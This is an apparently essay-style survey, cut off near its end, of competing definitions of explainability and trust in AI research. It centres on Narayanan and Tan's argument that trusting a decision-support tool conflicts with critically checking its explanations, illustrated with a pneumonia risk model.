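# Competing definitions of explainability and trust in explainable AI, and the tension between them

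## What explainability and trust mean in research on AI

Research on explainable artificial intelligence tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or who live with the results. Research on trust in AI asks when people rely on such systems, in what frame of mind, and whether they should. Developers, regulators and researchers commonly want systems that people can understand and also trust. Whether a user can do both at the same moment is disputed, and much of the dispute depends on how "explainability" and "trust" are defined.

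Suppose an emergency doctor is treating a patient who has pneumonia and asthma. A decision-support program estimates that the patient's risk of death is low and recommends treatment at home. Its explanation lists the facts about the patient that most affected the estimate, and shows that asthma lowered the estimated risk. The example is based on a real model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 and that Lipton (2016) discusses in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The model was trained to predict death from pneumonia, and it gave asthmatic patients a lower risk because those in the training data had received more aggressive treatment and so had died less often. A hospital that used the model for triage would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive.

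Researchers have defended several meanings of both "explainable" and "trust". If the program is explainable, that list might help the doctor understand the whole model, or only the reason for this one output. If the doctor trusts the program, they might rely on its output to send the patient home, feel confident in it, or feel something closer to what the patient feels towards the doctor.

### Definitions of explainability

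*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) provides a common starting point. It adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and it treats "explainability" as a synonym. The definition doesn't specify who the observer is or what kind of understanding counts, and researchers still use the terms loosely. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) collects a range of definitions. Some describe a machine's ability to explain its own output, while others describe a benefit to people, who come to understand how an algorithm reaches its decisions.

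Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers called their models interpretable as if everyone knew what the word meant, when they were using it in different senses. Some meant transparency, which is an understanding of how the model works. Others meant post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output added afterwards, while the model's workings stay hidden.

Transparency comes at three levels. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has a plain meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for all patients whose blood pressure exceeds a certain figure. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, one can prove that training will settle on a single solution,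 but Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep neural networks. With a simulatable model, the doctor could redo the calculation for this patient. With a decomposable one, the doctor could read down the weights and notice that the one for asthma has the wrong sign. Algorithmic transparency matters only to whoever trains the model, so the doctor has no use for it.

In Lipton's view, simple types of model are not automatically interpretable. A linear model with a vast number of inputs may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Individual weights can also mislead. For example, the association between flu vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also record old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

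Post-hoc explanations can take many forms, such as a sentence in ordinary language, a picture, or a set of similar past cases ("this tumour looks like these other malignant ones"). They are attractive because developers can keep an opaque model without losing any of its accuracy. They also resemble the way people explain their decisions, which is by giving reasons rather than describing the mechanisms of the brain. However, a post-hoc explanation may not describe how the model actually produced its output. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose the actions and researchers trained a second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given. The second model's text could sound right and still misdescribe what the first model had done. A doctor with a post-hoc explanation has to judge whether the stated reasons are good ones for this patient, and usually has to assume that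 those reasons produced the output.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *local explanation* concerns one output, while a *global explanation* concerns how the system works in general. The list under the doctor's recommendation is local, as is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may make the map look very different. Another local method fits a small linear model that imitates the large one only for cases close to the one being explained. The doctor cannot tell from a local explanation whether asthma lowers the estimate for everybody or only for patients much like this one. A global explanation would have shown the pattern across all patients, and the hospital could have caught it before anyone was ill. Local explanations therefore leave the doctor to check each case during treatment, while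 global ones allow the system to be checked earlier, under less pressure, and probably by different people.

Miller considered explanation from the listener's side. He argued that researchers in the field had relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although philosophers and psychologists had studied the question for decades. He surveyed more than 250 social science publications and took from them the definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and the finding that such questions are *contrastive*. People ask why P happened rather than Q, where Q, the "foil", is what they had expected. His example is a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If asked why a picture shows a beetle rather than a spider, the program need only cite the six legs. A full account would also have to cite the eyes, the wings and the missing sting.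 Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions, asked out of curiosity, have no foil, but Miller thinks the contrastive form is the one people find natural and can cope with.

On this definition, a list of influential facts may not be an explanation. Miller calls the extraction of causes "causal attribution" and says that presenting a chain of causes to a layperson does not amount to explaining. The doctor's question is presumably "why home rather than the ward?", and a good answer would pick out the one or two facts that separate the two. This requires the doctor to have an expectation and state it, or the system to guess it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes contrastive explanations from counterfactual ones, which state what small change in the input would have led to another output. Where only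 two outputs are possible, as with home or ward, the two kinds are hard to tell apart.

Miller also separates explanation from *justification*, which gives reasons why a decision is good but need not describe how the system reached it. A program could justify sending the patient home by citing good vital signs and never mention asthma. The distinction matters because explainer and listener may want different things. The doctor wants to understand the decision, but Miller observes that if the designers want to win the doctor's trust, a convincing but less likely explanation may serve them better than the true cause.

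### Definitions of trust

Definitions of trust vary even more widely, but *Dis/Trust and data-driven technologies* identifies two traits that recur across disciplines. The person who trusts enters an unequal relationship voluntarily, and the inequality carries some risk. The doctor who follows the program takes such a risk on the patient's behalf.

Psychologists usually define trust in terms of risk. Their most common definition is "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", which Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, trace to work on trust between people. One version adds that this willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will perform a particular action. Neither version requires the trusting person to hold any particular view of the other's character. A doctor who is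 willing to let the program's estimate decide where the patient sleeps tonight trusts the program in this sense, even if the doctor would describe it as a calculator.

Other definitions put the expectation first. The one most cited in automation research describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. In practice this often means only expecting the program to perform well. Lipton pointed out that if trust is only confidence in a model's performance, a sufficiently accurate model has earned it and an explanation adds nothing. He also considered that trust might be a feeling of ease with a model one understands, even if the understanding has no practical use. It might be confidence that the model will do well on the real objective after being trained on a different one. The pneumonia model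 would fail that test because it learned to predict deaths under the old treatment. Or trust might be a readiness to hand over control, in which case it matters *which* cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Leaving a model unsupervised does no extra harm if it errs only where doctors also err, but a model that sends asthmatics home makes a mistake most doctors would not, so there is a reason to keep a doctor watching.

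Philosophers tend to define trust as more than an expectation. In her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust", Annette Baier wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, 2025) interprets this as the contrast between a failed prediction and a broken moral commitment. I am disappointed if my car does not start, but if a friend passes on my secret, I am betrayed and may fairly demand an apology. Baier traced betrayal to the goodwill we assume in those we trust. Later philosophers have traced it to other things, including the trusted person's commitment to do what we count on them to do.

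If that is what trust is, it is doubtful that anyone can properly trust a pneumonia model, since it has no goodwill and has made no commitments. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues conclude that we should speak of relying on AI and keep the word "trust" for the people who design and deploy it, since they can answer for what goes wrong. Some critics quoted by Everett and colleagues go further and call trust in AI "conceptual nonsense". Everett and colleagues reply that people still treat AI systems as social agents. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That is evidence about how people speak and perhaps how they feel, but it cannot show that trust in AI is fitting, which is what the philosophers questioned.

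In *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI*, Narayanan and Tan (2023) use Baier's contrast between betrayal and disappointment to mark two attitudes a person may have, without deciding whether the object deserves either. Whether someone feels betrayed depends on how they see the reasons for the failure, and they may see them wrongly. A doctor who has worked with a program for years may feel let down by it as if by a colleague, and that is enough to describe the doctor's state of mind.

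### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, treat *trust* as reliance plus an "extra factor", a further attitude or belief that rival accounts describe differently. *Reliance* is acting on the assumption that a person or thing will do its job, whatever one's attitude to it. For example, we rely on the bus because it always comes on time. *Trustworthiness* is whatever makes a person or thing worth trusting, whether or not anybody does.

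Their example of the difference between reliance, trust and trustworthiness is Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients relied on her, in that they presumably took what she prescribed. Very likely they also trusted her, believing that she was competent and had their interests at heart. She was not trustworthy, but they did not know she was unqualified, and knowing would have changed their attitude. A pharmacist who filled her prescriptions because the forms were in order, with no opinion of her, would have relied on her without trusting her. People can also wrongly withhold trust from a doctor who deserves it because of prejudice about the doctor's gender or race.

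Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that some authors use "trustworthiness" to mean an objective attribute of an AI system, while others use it to mean the user's perception of that attribute. Everett and colleagues distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness. They point out that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot program anyone's trust in it, because people form their impressions from limited and sometimes irrelevant cues. From here on, "trustworthiness" means the actual property.

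### Why the definitions diverge

The meaning of "trust" in AI research depends partly on how researchers measure it. Everett and colleagues review psychological research in which "trust" may mean an assessment of what a system can do, a reported willingness to rely on it, or the act of relying on it. Questionnaires often mix the first two, with "Do you trust ChatGPT?" appearing beside "Is ChatGPT reliable?" Behavioural studies record whether people follow the system's advice, which other researchers classify as persuasion. The results can differ with the measure. In one cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, but they revised their judgements about equally after advice from either.

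People also look for more than one quality in an AI system, and which qualities matter depends on its use. Everett and colleagues distinguish *performance trust*, which concerns whether a system does its job accurately, from *moral trust*, which concerns whether it seems ethical and sincere. Their review suggests that performance matters more for a map application and morality more for an autonomous weapon. A survey of 48,340 people found that they were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than in human resources. A single figure for "trust in AI" averages over these differences. It also averages over users' motives, which matter because people are less likely to call an unfair decision unjust when they benefit from it.

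The disciplines also begin from different questions. The paper by Tropmann-Frick and colleagues has a section by a specialist from each of four fields. Computer scientists break trust into properties they can measure, such as fairness, robustness and privacy, though the authors concede that these capture only part of it. In sociology, Niklas Luhmann described trust as a way of coping with a world too complex to know, in which a person decides to stop looking for more information and accepts the risk. Philosophers ask about competence, motive and moral expectation. In European law, trust is a condition for a working single market. One definition is unlikely to serve all of these purposes.

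In *The epistemologies of trust*, Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), a group at George Washington University, argue that "trustworthy AI" has no agreed definition because four worldviews differ on what would count as knowledge about trust, a disagreement that more technical work will not resolve. On the *technocratic* view, trust is something to measure. On the *relational* view, it concerns agency and a social contract. A summary by the university's Elliott School (2026) attributes this view to Joubin, who sees trust as a dynamic between user and application, never simply a property of the machine. The *critical* view sets trust against power, and the *pragmatic* view treats it as "pedestrian verification". Technocrats on a hospital board would want the pneumonia model's error rates, while a critic on the same board might ask who chose the model and who bears the harm when it fails.

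The paper grew out of conversations among the heads of institutes at one university, so it describes a range of positions but not how many people hold them. Similar positions appear in other work. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo (2026) takes a relational position against the European Union's framework, which treats trust as something that one can design for and evaluate. Drawing on African communitarian philosophy, Amugongo describes trust as a relationship that developers build over time with the communities their systems affect. Mehrotra and colleagues searched the proceedings of two leading conferences on AI ethics and found 241 articles that used the word "trustworthiness". They kept 43 after screening out articles for several reasons, including calling for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it. They found that the remaining articles favoured technical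 precision over social questions, and that those with the power to define trustworthiness had shaped the concept.

Broniatowski and colleagues and Tropmann-Frick and colleagues both give up on a single definition. They propose treating trust as a "boundary" object or concept, a term from the sociology of science for something that several groups can work on together while each understands it in its own way. This may well help a committee keep talking, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether explanations increase trust, because the answer could depend on which group's definition is used.

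### From explanation to trust to adoption

Much of the field has nevertheless assumed that explanations make people trust AI systems and that trust makes people adopt them. Miller called this the "running hypothesis" behind the revival of explainable AI. Many applications had found few users, partly because people did not trust them, and researchers expected that with more transparent systems "users will be better equipped to understand and therefore trust" what the machine did. On this view, the emergency doctor ignores the program when it gives only a number and starts using it once it gives reasons.

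Narayanan and Tan connect this pattern of reasoning to information systems research, especially the Technology Acceptance Model. Davis proposed the model in 1989 to explain why people adopt a new technology, with perceived usefulness and ease of use as the main factors. In models of this type, acceptance is the goal, and everything else, including trust, has value as a means to it. Explanation then becomes another means, a step before trust.

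Policy documents link trust to the adoption of AI. The European Commission's ethics guidelines call trustworthiness "a prerequisite for people and societies" to develop and use AI. According to Tropmann-Frick and colleagues, the Commission uses the notion of trust to promote acceptance of AI across the member states. They also say that the EU's AI Act makes trust a guiding principle of the whole regulatory strategy, although the word "trustworthiness" appears in only two of its articles, the statement of purpose and the one on voluntary codes of conduct. There is also a commercial interest in trust. Everett and colleagues describe computer scientists who want their systems to be trusted so that people will adopt them.

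The assumption that explainability leads to trust is still current. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites several earlier studies for the view that trustworthiness is the primary objective of explainability, and presents a framework in which explainability is the first requirement for trustworthiness. The framework aims for effective explanations, meaning ones that let users understand and trust AI-driven decisions. Narayanan and Tan report that people ordinarily consider it uncontroversial to pursue explainable and trusted AI together.

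## Why checking an AI's explanations seems incompatible with trusting it

Narayanan and Tan reject the common view. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only if the decision-maker thinks critically about it, whereas trusting a system means putting questions about its reliability out of mind. On their view, a hospital that wants its doctors to trust a program and also think critically about its explanations is asking for incompatible attitudes. Whether they are right depends largely on what trust involves. They take their account of trust from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, and note that it is close to another account, which defines trusting something as relying on it without monitoring it.

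### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Baier and most philosophers after her held that we can trust only agents, since objects have no goodwill and make no commitments. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes another form of trust, which we can also have in objects. Nguyen keeps Baier's test, which treats talk of betrayal as a sign of trust, and observes that people also talk this way about objects. Earthquake survivors write that the ground betrayed them, and people say the same of their memory when it fails.

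This form of trust is more than reliance. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground but doesn't trust it in Nguyen's sense, because they examine it before each step. On a pavement, the same person does trust the ground, relying on it just as much while thinking about something else.

Nguyen's main example is a climbing rope. A novice halfway up a wall depends on the rope for their life. They may have read, and have every reason to believe, that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, yet they still worry. Nguyen would say that the novice relies on the rope but does not yet fully trust it. An experienced climber gives the rope no thought and can concentrate on the climb. The climbing teacher Arno Ilgner helps novices reach this state by having them climb a little above the last anchor, jump off, and repeat this until it becomes boring, then do the same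 from higher up. The practice gives novices, who already had good evidence that the rope was safe, enough confidence to stop thinking about it.

Trust can also disappear while a person's beliefs stay the same. Another driver once swerved across a country road and hit Nguyen's car head-on. Afterwards Nguyen thought no worse of the average driver and relied on other drivers as much as before, but could not stop being suspicious of them.

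Nguyen defines trusting X to do P as having "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". Trusting a source of information, such as a doctor, a watch or a search engine, means taking this attitude to whatever it delivers on a given subject. The attitude has two levels, which Nguyen models on Richard Holton's account of resolutions. For Holton, a resolution to run every morning combines an intention to run with a second intention not to let anything deflect the first. Trust likewise combines a disposition to accept immediately that X will do P with a disposition to deflect questions about accepting it. If the emergency doctor trusts the pneumonia program in this sense, they start on the discharge papers when it recommends treatment at home. If they wonder how good the program is with asthmatics, they tend to let the thought go.

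The second level separates trust from merely not having thought about something. A hiker on an ordinary path may walk for a while without checking each step, but will start checking at the first rough patch because they aren't disposed to resist questioning the path. Nguyen calls this neutral state non-trust. *Distrust* is an actively questioning attitude, like that of the walker in the muddy field.

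A person who trusts in this way may be good at weighing evidence but is disposed not to start weighing it. Strong enough reasons can overcome this disposition, but not every reason to doubt that X will do P is strong enough to do so. For example, one uneven slab does not make us distrust the pavement. A person can also question a single claim without losing the disposition. Nguyen imagines a friend with an encyclopedic knowledge of films. If Nguyen found good reason to think the friend was wrong about the cast of one film, Nguyen would question that claim and go on accepting the others. Trust ends only when any consideration at all is enough to start the questioning. Since dispositions can be stronger or weaker, trust comes in degrees.

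This does not require trust to be blind at first. People may investigate for years before they trust, as a climber may with a rope, or they may trust without any reasons, like a toddler who eats what a parent hands over. People can also question a thing in general while trusting it in particular instances. In Nguyen's example, Esi studies how human memory fails and accepts that her own does too. She still trusts her memory as long as she does not question what she remembers of her breakfast or the time of her doctor's appointment.

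Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because their attention is limited. We settle some questions so that we can think about others. Someone who decides in the morning to cook a stir-fry buys the ingredients in the evening without reconsidering the menu. We also cannot hold a long chain of reasoning in mind all at once, so we have to build on conclusions we remember even when we have forgotten the evidence for them. When we trust other people and objects, we rely on them as we rely on our own memory. Nguyen and Nguyen's spouse share a shopping list on their phones, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it without working out who entered which item, relying on thinking done earlier and elsewhere. A doctor who questioned every thermometer, laboratory result and dosage table would have little time to treat patients.

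*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling explanation as a search through networks of knowledge. It finds that explanation has limits even when knowledge is complete, communication is perfect and both parties want the same thing. Explainers who know more may find it harder to explain what they know. People may therefore need to trust AI permanently, not just until better explanations arrive. If so, avoiding the conflict by giving up on trust and relying on explanations alone would have significant drawbacks.

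The attitude is also dangerous, because it saves effort by removing checks that could catch errors before they affect what we think and do. Nguyen compares adopting it to opening a border between two countries. The risk grows with the complexity of what we trust, because something like a search engine can change how it works without its users knowing. For such cases, Nguyen extends the idea of gullibility to people who are too quick to build a new technology into their thinking.

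Nguyen is confident that the unquestioning attitude exists but much less confident in the two-level analysis of it, and presents the attitude as one form of trust alongside those that other philosophers have described. An argument based on this account therefore applies only to the extent that people want *this* kind of trust in AI.

### Trust as the absence of monitoring

Other writers describe trust as relying on someone or something with little or no monitoring. Monitoring here means checking, after deciding to rely, whether the job has been done. Onora O'Neill implicitly took this view in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, where she warned that trying to rebuild public trust through ever tighter institutional controls puts trust at risk, because control expresses a lack of trust.

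Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), apply the idea to doctors who use medical AI. They draw on earlier work with Eleonora Viganò that distinguishes three forms of trust:

- *Simple trust* is a disposition to rely on something without monitoring it, in the absence of any belief about whether it is trustworthy.
- *Reflective trust* is just the belief that it is trustworthy, however closely one monitors it.
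- *Paradigmatic trust* is the belief that it is trustworthy together with reliance without monitoring.

For Ferrario and Loi, paradigmatic trust must also be justified and warranted. It is *justified* if the person has good grounds for the belief, and *warranted* if the system's actual trustworthiness causes the belief. The patients of Zholia Alemi, the unqualified psychiatrist, may have had reasonable grounds for believing in her, but their trust was unwarranted because she was not trustworthy. The belief must also be the reason the person monitors less.

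By combining the presence or absence of such a belief with high or low monitoring, Ferrario and Loi arrive at four types of physician.

| | Low monitoring | High monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified and warranted belief that the AI is trustworthy** | The trained, technology-savvy physician: paradigmatic trust | The careful, critical physician: reflective trust only |
| **No such belief** | The naïve enthusiast: simple trust, or paradigmatic trust without warrant | The sceptic: very little trust or none |

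The trained physician has used the system many times, knows what kinds of error it makes and has gone through its internal logic with the engineers who designed it. They therefore rely on it with hardly any checking. The naïve enthusiast checks just as little, but only because colleagues spoke well of the system or its interface was pleasant to use. The sceptic started the job a few days ago, has never used the system, and monitors it closely to find out whether it works. The careful physician believes that the system does what it promises as long as someone supervises it and catches the obvious errors, so they keep supervising it.

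If the pneumonia program recommended sending an asthmatic patient home, the careful physician and the sceptic would be the most likely to check the explanation and notice the error. The trained physician might have found the fault earlier, while learning how the program worked, but would probably miss any fault they hadn't found by then, because even well-founded trust can lead a doctor to stop checking.

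Monitoring is a matter of degree. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò allow for this by combining the three forms of trust with Mariarosaria Taddeo's work on trust between artificial agents. In Taddeo's account, an agent's trustworthiness justifies leaving it unsupervised, which saves effort for whoever trusts it. On the combined account, trust falls as monitoring rises. Suppose two doctors both believe, on good grounds, that the program is trustworthy. If one checks every second recommendation and the other every twentieth, the second doctor trusts it more. Researchers can measure monitoring, so they can estimate trust in this sense without asking people how trusting they feel.

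However, the number of checks a person makes can be a misleading measure of their trust. Ferrario and Loi describe a physician who believes in a system after reading about its good test results in a journal, but who has no choice about whether to supervise it and wishes they could. This physician does little monitoring, but not because of this belief, so Ferrario and Loi do not count it as warranted paradigmatic trust. Even when a system's trustworthiness does cause a doctor's trust, the doctor may still trust it too much or too little.

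Nguyen's account emphasizes what a person is disposed to think about, and the other emphasizes what they are disposed to check, but the two usually agree about cases. On either account, a doctor who has no time to check the program's recommendations but worries about them for the whole shift lacks trust. Both accounts also imply that a doctor who routinely examines a system's outputs does not fully trust it, and this is the implication that matters for explanations.

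### The argument that trust and scrutiny exclude each other

Narayanan and Tan's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The explanations that a decision-support tool gives serve their moral purposes only if the decision-maker monitors the tool carefully and reflects critically on what the explanations contain.
2. To trust the tool is to have a disposition to put questions about its reliability out of mind.
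3. One person cannot hold both of these attitudes towards the same tool at the same time.
4. So if we ask a decision-maker both to trust the tool and to use its explanations as they are meant to be used, we ask for something that person cannot do.

Narayanan and Tan call the result an "intractable implementation gap" between the two principles and what people can put into practice. They describe the attitude in the premise about explanations as *deliberative* and the attitude in the premise about trust as *unquestioning*.

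The pneumonia case supports the claim that explanations need a deliberative user. The list of influential facts can protect an asthmatic patient only if the doctor reads it, notices that asthma lowered the estimated risk and asks whether that makes sense. A doctor who glances at the list, is reassured that it exists and discharges the patient has acted as if the program had given no reasons. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, authors who expect explanations to create trust concentrate on only one of their two uses, showing that a prediction is correct. An explanation can also show that a prediction is wrong, which should make the user trust it less. Both uses are risky if the user reads the explanation uncritically. In a study of skin images reported by Digital Health Insights, AI explanations often made participants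 more confident in wrong answers, while trained clinicians were much harder to persuade and more likely to use the explanations to test their own reasoning.

Explanations can be useful without a deliberative user, and Narayanan and Tan do not claim otherwise. After a harmful malfunction, investigators can use them to trace what happened and prevent a recurrence. Patients and loan applicants may need them to contest a decision or give informed consent. These benefits don't depend on what the doctor was thinking at the time. The premise is most convincing for explanations meant to improve the decision the doctor is about to make.

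The premise about trust describes only a state of mind. Philosophers who think that trusting a machine is a category mistake can therefore still accept the argument, if they agree that people take an unquestioning attitude towards AI and that this attitude is sometimes desirable. Narayanan and Tan's argument requires only that trust include this attitude, so they allow that trust may also involve other beliefs or expectations.

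The same conflict may arise if the doctor trusts the people and organisations behind the program rather than the program itself. This is a difficulty for the proposal by Tropmann-Frick and colleagues that we should merely rely on AI and keep our trust for its designers. A doctor who never wonders whether the designers did their job properly has little reason to check the program's explanations.

Narayanan and Tan use the example of Zoe, a clinician who uses an AI tool for prescriptions, to show how trust might form in practice. They say that someone like her could quite possibly help to develop the tool. Clinicians and developers often negotiate over such systems for a long time, and her clinical experience could end up in the model's parameters. If she then believes that the tool suits her needs, she is more likely to use it with an unquestioning attitude. Having helped to build it makes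 her less inclined to look for bad recommendations, even though her expertise would help her to recognise them.

Fear of liability might keep Zoe checking. Narayanan and Tan consider that a well-resourced regulator could review and validate tools like hers and limit clinicians' professional liability, in which case she might not be personally liable for harm from the tool's errors. Such a rule might well be fair to Zoe, but it would remove one of her reasons to keep checking.

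The weakest part of the argument is the claim that one person cannot hold both attitudes. Nguyen's account allows some questioning, since Esi questions memory in general and still trusts her own. A doctor could presumably study a global explanation of the pneumonia program, discuss its weaknesses at a conference and then accept its recommendations on the ward without question, all while trusting it in Nguyen's sense. But a doctor who examines a local explanation to decide whether to accept the recommendation it accompanies is questioning a particular output, which trust in a source of information rules out. The conflict is therefore much sharper for local explanations than for global ones.

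A general disposition not to question allows rare exceptions. Nguyen can question the friend's claim about one film and keep trusting the friend, and perhaps the doctor can weigh one explanation and keep trusting the program. But a doctor who followed a policy requiring them to weigh the explanation in every serious case would no longer have that disposition. Nor can the doctor safely scrutinize only the wrong recommendations, since the purpose of scrutiny is to find out which ones are wrong. Some philosophers suggest that the doctor could wait for signs of error without searching for them, an attitude known as epistemic vigilance.

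The conflict is also weaker if trust comes in degrees. Atf and Lewis repeat Narayanan and Tan's dilemma when discussing why explanations do not always increase trust. In their version, "full trust" means "not constantly doubting AI", which leaves room for partial trust and occasional doubt. A doctor could check one recommendation in five and trust the program moderately. The doctor would still face a trade-off, because each additional check makes catching an error more likely but uses some of the attention that trust was supposed to save.

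Users can also alternate between the two attitudes. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, recommends that users "remain vigilant" and reassess their trust periodically, because AI systems keep changing after people have begun to rely on them. A hospital could, for example, review the program every month and let its doctors trust it in between. Premise 3 does not rule this out, because it concerns attitudes held at the same time. A monthly review would probably find a fault that affects every asthmatic patient, but too late for those the doctors had already sent home.

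The premise therefore holds for a user who is expected to trust a system fully and also weigh the explanation of each output before acting on it. It does not follow that someone who trusts a system can never examine it.

### Whether explanations can justify less checking

Narayanan and Tan ask whether explanations can still serve their purpose once a user trusts the system. Ferrario and Loi ask whether explanations can give the user a good reason to trust it in the first place. For explainability to "foster trust in AI", they argue, explanations would have to help justify and help cause a doctor's belief that the AI is trustworthy, and that belief would have to lead the doctor to monitor the AI less. They are asking when a doctor *should* trust an AI system, which is a separate question from whether doctors in fact trust explainable systems more. Only experiments can answer the second question.

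In the simplest version of Ferrario and Loi's account, trustworthiness is reliability, and an explanation is not evidence of reliability. The list under the pneumonia estimate does not show how often such estimates are correct, which the doctor would have to learn from tests of the system. They argue that explanations contribute to reliability, if at all, because someone uses them to monitor the system more.

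They divide a doctor's use of a medical AI into two stages. Before using it on patients, the doctor may try it on test cases, compare its results with those of other physicians, and form an idea of what it can do. Once it is in clinical use, the explanations help mainly with suspicious outputs. If the program gives a low risk for a patient who is struggling to breathe, for example, the doctor consults the explanation to decide whether this is an unusual but valid case or an error. This is a way of monitoring the program. If trust means little or no monitoring, the doctor is not trusting the program while using explanations this way, and having a better way to check it is no reason to check it less.

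Much of a doctor's monitoring has nothing to do with explanations. A doctor may discuss an output with colleagues or the patient, ask whether the training data were biased, and analyse past errors. An explanation leaves many of these questions open, and a doctor might have good reason to monitor less without one. Ferrario and Loi conclude that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify less monitoring. They accept that some doctors may monitor less when given an explanation, but regard those doctors as misguided and would not count the resulting trust as justified and warranted.

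This argument rests only on the definition of trust as reliance with little monitoring and the observation that people who use explanations properly are monitoring. It doesn't assume that two attitudes can't coexist in the mind. Its conclusion is also narrower, applying only to the *user's* trust in the AI system. Ferrario and Loi think that explanations may well contribute to the public's trust in a doctor and an AI system working together, a pair they call the AI-user dyad.

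An obvious objection is that checking can lead to trust over time. A doctor who has checked a hundred recommendations and found the reasons sound every time seems justified in checking less from then on. Nguyen's climber learns to trust the rope in much this way, by falling on it repeatedly.

Ferrario and Loi reply that past checks cannot raise the trust the doctor had while making them. Explanations can raise trust in later use only if they led to a more reliable system, for instance by helping engineers find and correct faults. Independent tests must then show whether the corrected system is more reliable. The test results justify the doctor in checking less, so the contribution of the explanations is "indirect and inessential".

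Ferrario and Loi give a similar answer about a patient who trusts a system because they learn that its developers used explanations to examine it before release. Doctors may accept test results more easily when explanations accompany them. But Ferrario and Loi consider it a mistake to place more confidence in an explainable model that has passed a few limited tests than in an opaque one that has succeeded on many more, and more varied, cases.

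The reply is persuasive about doctors at work, but "inessential" seems too strong. The hospital records behind the pneumonia model reflected the extra treatment that asthmatic patients had received, so the model's low estimates for them would have appeared correct in a test on similar records. The fault was visible in how the model used asthma, but not in its accuracy. Ferrario and Loi could answer that a better test would have revealed it, such as a trial in which doctors followed the model's advice, but that trial would have put asthmatic patients in danger. Explanations can therefore provide evidence about reliability that ordinary tests miss. Here the evidence was a reason to distrust the model, and whoever examined it before release could have acted on it without doctors having to study explanations during treatment.

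The objection also does little to solve Narayanan and Tan's problem. Suppose a hundred careful checks give the doctor good reason to trust the program. If the doctor then comes to trust it in Nguyen's sense, the doctor will stop checking carefully, and no one will weigh the explanation of the next recommendation. The explanations will have helped produce trust, as the field hoped, but the doctor will no longer use them. If the next patient belongs to a group not represented among the first hundred, the earlier checks will not protect that patient.

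### Premises open to denial

The conflict arises only if three assumptions are all true, and anyone who wants AI to be both explainable and trusted can reject any one of them.

One option is to change the definition of trust. Much of the experimental literature, as Narayanan and Tan note, equates trust with appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A doctor could do that while examining every explanation. Nguyen claims to describe only one form of trust, so another definition is compatible with that account. But anyone who adopts one has to show that it keeps what made trust attractive, because the new kind of trust saves no attention if the doctor still has to study every recommendation.

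The argument also depends on the assumption that explanations are meant to help the user judge the system's recommendation. If they were mainly meant to help investigators after an accident, a doctor who trusted the system without checking them would not defeat their purpose. Explanations might also help the doctor think about the patient without having to judge the program.

The remaining assumption is that the same person must both trust the program and question it. Cheon argues in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (2025) that making algorithms explicable supports warranted trust among the people who receive decisions and enhances the autonomy of those who make them. On that view, the patient trusts the program and the doctor remains free to question it. Narayanan and Tan themselves suggest arrangements that assign trust and deliberation to different parties. A hospital could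 have its doctors scrutinise the program so that patients can trust the result, but this would take up the doctors' time with every patient. Or it could have a separate team scrutinise the program so that the doctors can trust it, but then nobody at the bedside would be looking for errors the team had missed.

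## Trust redefined as reliance that matches reliability

If trust means only that people rely on a system as far as they should, the emergency doctor can trust the pneumonia program and examine its explanations at the same time. But this may resolve the conflict only by changing what "trust" means. A hospital could define "trust" as a willingness to read explanations carefully, and its doctors could then easily trust the program while examining its explanations. They would still have to decide, for each patient, whether to study the program's reasons or use the time for something else.

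### What a new definition of trust has to do

In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) treats defining trust as "conceptual engineering", which means asking which concept it would be best for people to have, as well as which one they already have. Viehoff collects four tests that philosophers of trust widely accept, to ensure that any new definition still describes trust.

- *Separating trust from reliance.* People need this distinction to manage their own vulnerability. We may have to rely on a slightly tipsy friend for the last lift home, or on a shaky bridge when a tiger is chasing us, without trusting either.
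- *Explaining behaviour.* "Because she trusted him" should be a good explanation of why someone acted, and trust should help to explain how people cooperate.
- *Tracking emotional responses.* When trust fails, people typically feel betrayed and not just disappointed.
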